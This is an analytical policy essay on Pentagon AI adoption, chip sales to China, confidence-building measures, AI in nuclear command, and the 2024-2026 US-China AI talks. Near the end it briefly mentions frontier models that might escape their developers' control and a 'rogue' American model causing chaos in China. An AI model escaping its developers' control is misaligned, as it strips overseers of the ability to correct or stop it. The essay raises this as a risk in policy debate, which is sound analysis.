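The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to spread AI well beyond targeting. It set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive internal rules on testing, contracting and hiring that no law requires. It also gave the department 30 days to adopt each new frontier model after its release. An official said the department had integrated one version of Google's Gemini within four days. ARI, an advocacy group, reports that the department created more than 100,000 AI agents in the first five months of the year but lagged in hiring people with AI skills.

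These are impressive figures for access to AI, but a unit can create an agent without changing how it works. The department had also promised initial demonstrations of its main AI projects by July. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the deadline and had said nothing since about the projects' status. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month rule and called for reliable, controllable AI, but didn't assign an office or any money to ensure this. The Pentagon had already ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to its testing office's staff and 80 percent to the office's budget in 2025.

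The dispute with Anthropic exposed another weakness. The company tried to enforce limits on how the military used Claude when it was the only frontier AI supplier authorized for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks. Horowitz and Kahn think the rupture came partly because what Amodei meant by "fully autonomous weapons" differed from the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapon systems. On May 1 the department raised the number of authorized suppliers to eight. That protects it from a dispute with any one company, but it now has more models to test, and Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in the staff or facilities to test them.

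Steckler explains why access is only a start. He finds eight kinds of barriers to adoption: technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. He cites Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory as a reason to look at all of them. His best example comes from his own branch, Army aviation. In Iraq in 2006, a brigade that paired helicopters with drones raised its mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The Army then spent a decade trying to make an aging drone, the Shadow, serve as extra eyes for Apache pilots. Units began deploying without their Shadows, yet the program lasted until 2025. The Royal Navy had made much the same mistake with carrier aircraft.

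Senior leaders cannot easily order units to trust AI. A defense official told Steckler that in 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis, the captain of a US warship delayed installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

The US military can adopt new technology quickly in the right conditions. LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, went from contract to combat in less than a year. The contract was worth $30 million, and the manufacturer may have had as few as fifteen employees. Making such drones by the million would be much harder, because many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. China therefore has an industrial advantage in precise mass that a better language model would do little to offset.

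This evidence supports Horowitz's middling grade for the Pentagon better than it supports any ranking of the two militaries. Researchers can see American successes and failures in public, but for China they have mostly requests, plans and complaints. They could easily underrate the United States because it is open about its failures, or overrate China because its plans are ambitious.

### Would selling chips help the PLA?

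In late 2025 the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Horowitz set out the dispute over the sales in the January 2026 collection by McGuire and colleagues. He wrote that greater access to American technology might help Chinese companies compete even at the frontier, or it might keep China dependent by weakening its incentive to invest in its own chipmakers and AI companies. Horowitz said he would bet on the first outcome but called it an open question. McGuire was much surer that the sales were a mistake, and estimated that they could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone.

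In Horowitz's theory, organization decides who benefits from AI, so a few months' lead in models shouldn't matter much. Chips still matter, because countries need them to use AI as well as to build it. Every user's request takes computing power, so a shortage of chips can stop a country from using a model it has already built. DeepSeek, for example, had trouble serving V4 to customers.

Chip sales would probably affect the PLA less than they would affect China's economy. Probasco and colleagues found requests for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and for language models trained on American hardware, and they conclude that looser controls would make military AI easier for China. That seems right, but an army needs far fewer chips than a national market does, and a government can supply its army first. If smugglers can supply a leading AI company, they can probably supply a military laboratory.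 More chips would also do little to fix poor data, weak testing or distrust of officers. The sales would help the PLA mainly by strengthening the commercial companies from which it is trying to buy.

In his April 2026 assessment of V4, McGuire wrote that closing the loopholes in American controls on chips, models and chipmaking tools would extend the American lead from months to years. By August, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, others were questioning whether the controls work at all, since they might only push Chinese companies to buy chips on the black market or work harder on making their own. V4 gives some support to both worries, because US officials say DeepSeek trained it on smuggled chips, and the company optimized it to run on Huawei's. If McGuire is right, though, stricter controls would make the best models matter more than Horowitz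 expects, because a lead of several years would give even a slow Pentagon time to adopt them before China caught up.

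## Talks with China on AI risk and nuclear command

Horowitz wants the United States to adopt military AI faster than China does, but he also thinks the two countries should talk about its dangers. Even governments preparing to fight each other usually don't want to start a war by accident. During the Cold War, this common interest led Washington and Moscow to try confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of accident or misreading. They set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous maneuvers by their navies and committed them to regular consultations.

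Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney proposed confidence-building measures as one model for managing the risks of military AI in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed the idea in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published eight days before Joe Biden became president. The day that paper came out, Horowitz and Kahn made the case for these measures to the incoming administration in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (2021).

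Horowitz and Scharre distinguish confidence-building measures from arms control, in which states give up a weapon or a way of using it. One of their main ideas is an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 accord. States would agree on how their drones and robotic ships behave near foreign forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and perhaps keep a hotline for questions. Other navies can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even though they can't read its software. Horowitz and Scharre offered the agreement as a subject for research, not a firm recommendation, and Horowitz was still raising it in 2026.

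Past agreements with China have a mixed record. The United States and China signed accords on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. India and China had agreements about their disputed border, but these didn't prevent deadly clashes in 2020. Both sides did mostly keep their promise not to use firearms, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably saved lives. They also cite a 2020 article by Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, that called for confidence-building measures on military AI. One officer's article gives little reason for optimism, but it shows that the idea received some consideration in the Chinese military.

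Sharing advice on testing has a drawback, because a rival that tests its AI better will also have better weapons. Horowitz would look for something like the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, which prevent unauthorized use without making the weapons more powerful. He admits it isn't clear what the AI equivalent would be.

### Which nuclear powers would automate?

An accident would be most dangerous in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and send orders. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued that a state's willingness to risk automation there depends on how confident it is in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from faster machines and takes on a new source of error,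 but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes may accept that risk. It might automate its warning system to react sooner, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that can stay out longer, or arrange for a machine to trigger retaliation.

The Soviet Union reportedly built something close to the last of these, a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, officers would activate it in a crisis, and its sensors would monitor for the light, radiation, shock and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected an attack and the General Staff didn't respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Scholars disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

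Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove the danger, because people can trust machines too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. They had the final say over firing, but they believed their automated radar. By contrast, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles with the "highest" confidence in 1983, the watch officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction, though he thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. A modern warning algorithm would have the further weakness of being trained on simulations, since there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from.

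Horowitz's 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which he wrote alone, keeps the argument about second strikes and adds one about timing. He expects people to overrate a new technology at first, then distrust it even as it improves, and finally judge it about right. The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. In the second, a military might reject a tool that could have exposed a false alarm. He also suggests autocrats may accept more risk, because automation leaves fewer people who could disobey an order to launch.

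Horowitz names North Korea and "even Pakistan" as states that might be tempted by automation, which fits the theory. Russia fits less well because it has one of the world's two largest arsenals, yet has shown more interest than any other country in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as its Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz attributes this interest mainly to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which is not the cause the theory proposes. But people in a country with a large arsenal can still feel unsafe. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, quotes two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system.

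Horowitz doesn't say how his theory applies to China, and it could imply either more or less automation. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) cites reports that China is enlarging its arsenal on a scale unmatched by any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. More weapons should make China more confident in its second strike and less inclined to automate. But the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, could make China more inclined to automate, as could Chinese leaders' distrust of their own officers.

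### The Biden administration's talks

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. In February 2023 it tried to spread this norm through its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a nonbinding set of principles. The first version included human control of nuclear weapons, but by November Washington had removed that clause so it wouldn't be a "stumbling block" for other governments. About sixty countries eventually endorsed the declaration, but China did not. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) that Beijing was trying to counter American efforts to set the rules and regarded "responsibility" as a politically charged word.

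Biden met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in California that same month. A Hong Kong newspaper had reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in nuclear command. But they agreed only that their experts would discuss AI risk, and left the nuclear question to their senior foreign policy officials. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests that China was cautious because the United States had already made the promise on its own, so it was offering nothing new in return, and because people tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it.

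In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American promise, according to Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*. American and Chinese officials then met in Geneva on May 14. Harjani's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) describes the officials as mid-level and says the meeting didn't aim for a substantive outcome. American officials had stressed beforehand that US policies weren't up for negotiation, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024). Scharre told the Associated Press that human control of nuclear weapons seemed "a low bar to clear" (Keaten 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*).

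China still hadn't promised human control in late June. The Washington Times (2024) reported then that the United States wanted that promise from the talks, along with a shared ranking of the risks of different military uses and an exchange of information about testing.

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. China was wary of American proposals in general, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to separate itself from Moscow to agree. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rates the talks' results as modest and this statement as the biggest advance.

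Horowitz was at the Pentagon for most of this period, but he made no well-known public statement in those years about the talks with China. The American positions in Geneva were the Biden administration's and not necessarily his. He did defend the Political Declaration as an official in January 2024, saying at an event transcribed in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024) that it created "strong norms of responsible behavior." He had been out of government for three months when Biden and Xi made their statement.

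He has since cited the statement approvingly. In his 2026 article he treats it as a sign that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. In a note he also counts China among the states that have said they will keep AI out of "key decision-making involving nuclear weapons," which is a generous reading of what Xi agreed to.

### What the statement leaves open

The American promise of 2022 covers actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, while the joint statement covers only the decision itself. Either country could use AI to interpret radar data, estimate the chance that an attack is real or rank the possible responses, and still comply as long as a person makes the final choice. If that person has only a few minutes and sees a high-confidence attack warning on a screen, they may exercise little independent judgment, as happened with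 the Patriot crews. The statement also doesn't rule out nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, which Horowitz and Scharre had suggested prohibiting in 2021.

Some of these gaps may be sensible. Horowitz's proposal would let states use AI to recognize patterns in warning data if a human still controls the launch. He thinks faster detection could give leaders more time to think, and that tired or frightened people make errors too. A ban on AI in warning systems would lose those benefits. But if those benefits depend on operators who know when to doubt the AI, a useful agreement would have to cover how operators are trained and how many remain on duty, neither of which the 2024 statement mentions.

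AI outside nuclear command could also create risks. Drones and sensors that track missile launchers or submarines might make a country fear losing its second-strike capability, which by Horowitz's reasoning would push it toward automation. He doubts that such tracking will work soon. An attacker would need to follow many mobile launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and communicating at sea is difficult. Still, a government may react to what it fears a rival can do, and promises about launch decisions would not reassure it.

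Checking compliance is harder than it would be for drones at sea, because outsiders cannot observe command software at work until it is too late. Neither government is likely to let the other inspect it. Horowitz and Scharre reply that verification may not be necessary. The United States wants human control for its own reasons, so it would lose little if China cheated, and most states would sign only if the promise matched what they already did. This is a convincing reason to sign. But the promise matters most for states that feel they need automatic retaliation, and those states would refuse to sign or would cheat. Horowitz concedes in his 2026 article that insecure nuclear states may be unwilling to join.

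Governments could learn something from talks, even without proof. CNAS (2026) recommended that experts from the two countries work out what human control means in practice. They might describe who reviews a warning, what evidence that person sees besides the algorithm's output, and how crews practice for false alarms. China could lie about all of this, but its account would have to fit what American intelligence already knew.

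### A summit without the great powers

Wider diplomacy on military AI has meanwhile lost support. REAIM is a series of international summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands began in 2023. About sixty countries endorsed the document from each of the first two summits, but only 35 endorsed the one from the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States and China did not endorse it, and both sent much smaller delegations than they had to the previous summit, in South Korea.

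Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, attributed the decline partly to the split between the United States and Europe under Donald Trump. Countries unsure of their relations with Washington hesitate to sign principles that it might oppose. Horowitz and Kahn advised middle powers to continue the summits regardless of how much the United States and China take part. The summits could help smaller militaries learn to use AI safely, and could take over some of the training work that the United States used to lead under the Political Declaration.

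This is reasonable advice for the middle powers, many of which are buying military AI with few rules of their own. It does little about the risk that two rival forces might misread each other, which is the problem that first interested Horowitz in confidence-building measures. Spain and South Korea can't settle how an American destroyer should respond to a Chinese drone. Horowitz also sits on an international commission on the subject, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether the summits should continue.

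### The 2026 dialogue

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing lapsed after Biden left office. According to CNAS, China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no discussions followed. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to open a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

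China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the first session of the AI dialogue had taken place during the latest round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two sides announced another round of AI talks for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's short account of the agreement in *Urgent* (2026) doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

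In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology," as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. A week after the speech, the November round was still due, and neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It isn't clear whether the round took place.

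The incident channel resembles the hotline that Horowitz and Scharre proposed, but they had in mind armed drones in disputed waters, while Bessent is concerned with frontier AI, the most capable models, which might escape their developers' control or help criminals attack banks. Such models also matter to armed forces, especially in cyber operations, but a treasury secretary talking to trade officials is unlikely to settle how either military uses them. Horowitz's 2026 article appeared before the first session, so it contains no assessment of the new dialogue.

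### Can China be a partner?

Supporters of the talks appeal to self-interest more than to trust. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a Carnegie article, admits that earlier dialogues failed. It argues for trying again because American models can now find software flaws that experts missed for decades, and Chinese models will probably soon do the same, so each country has reason to worry about misuse of the other's models. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) adds that a rogue American model could cause chaos in China and threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Former American officials told Chow that talks also help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Beijing presumably expects to learn something too.

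The sceptics' best evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva. *MAD problem* cites people familiar with the meeting who said that the United States sent security officials and technical experts, while China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips. China had also broken off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The Geneva account relies on anonymous sources and may give only the American side, but it is consistent with what Beijing has said since. Before the September session, China's state broadcaster demanded in a post that the United States separate any "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition and apply any rules to its own companies first.

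Some Chinese officials fear that American companies use talk of safety to control how AI develops, or that requests for safety data are a way to steal secrets. These fears could explain China's reported behavior in Geneva even if it had no plan to use the talks as leverage.

China evidently did not make every agreement depend on its chip demand, since it agreed to the nuclear statement six months after Geneva, while the controls were still in place. This supports Horowitz only to a limited extent, because China gave up little by agreeing if it never intended to automate a launch.

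Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI can add greatly to a state's power, and that a country that limited itself while its rival cheated could suffer badly. They are objecting to more ambitious measures than Horowitz proposes. Horowitz and Scharre recognized the same danger in 2021, and thought democracies were more exposed to it because they are more likely to keep the agreements they sign. They therefore preferred informal measures that don't require anyone to give up a capability.

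Informal measures are also open to cheating. Suppose a Chinese drone ship blocks an American one, and Beijing reports through the agreed channel that its software failed. The report may prevent a fight if it is true, but if it is false, China has tested the American response and escaped the blame. The United States could do the same to China. Neither side could tell from a single report whether the other was lying, but it could from a run of convenient malfunctions in the same disputed waters. The channel would therefore be more useful if both militaries kept a shared record of incidents and met regularly to review it, as the American and Soviet navies did.

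The present arrangement makes such meetings less likely. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, China can easily ask for relief from chip restrictions in exchange for cooperation on safety, and a quarrel over tariffs could end both the dialogue and the negotiations. CNAS has urged the two governments to hold working-level talks on nuclear operations and to add conventional weapons to the agenda. Those talks would need officers who run warning centers and command ships, and they would be more likely to survive the next trade dispute if the two militaries held them separately from the trade negotiations.
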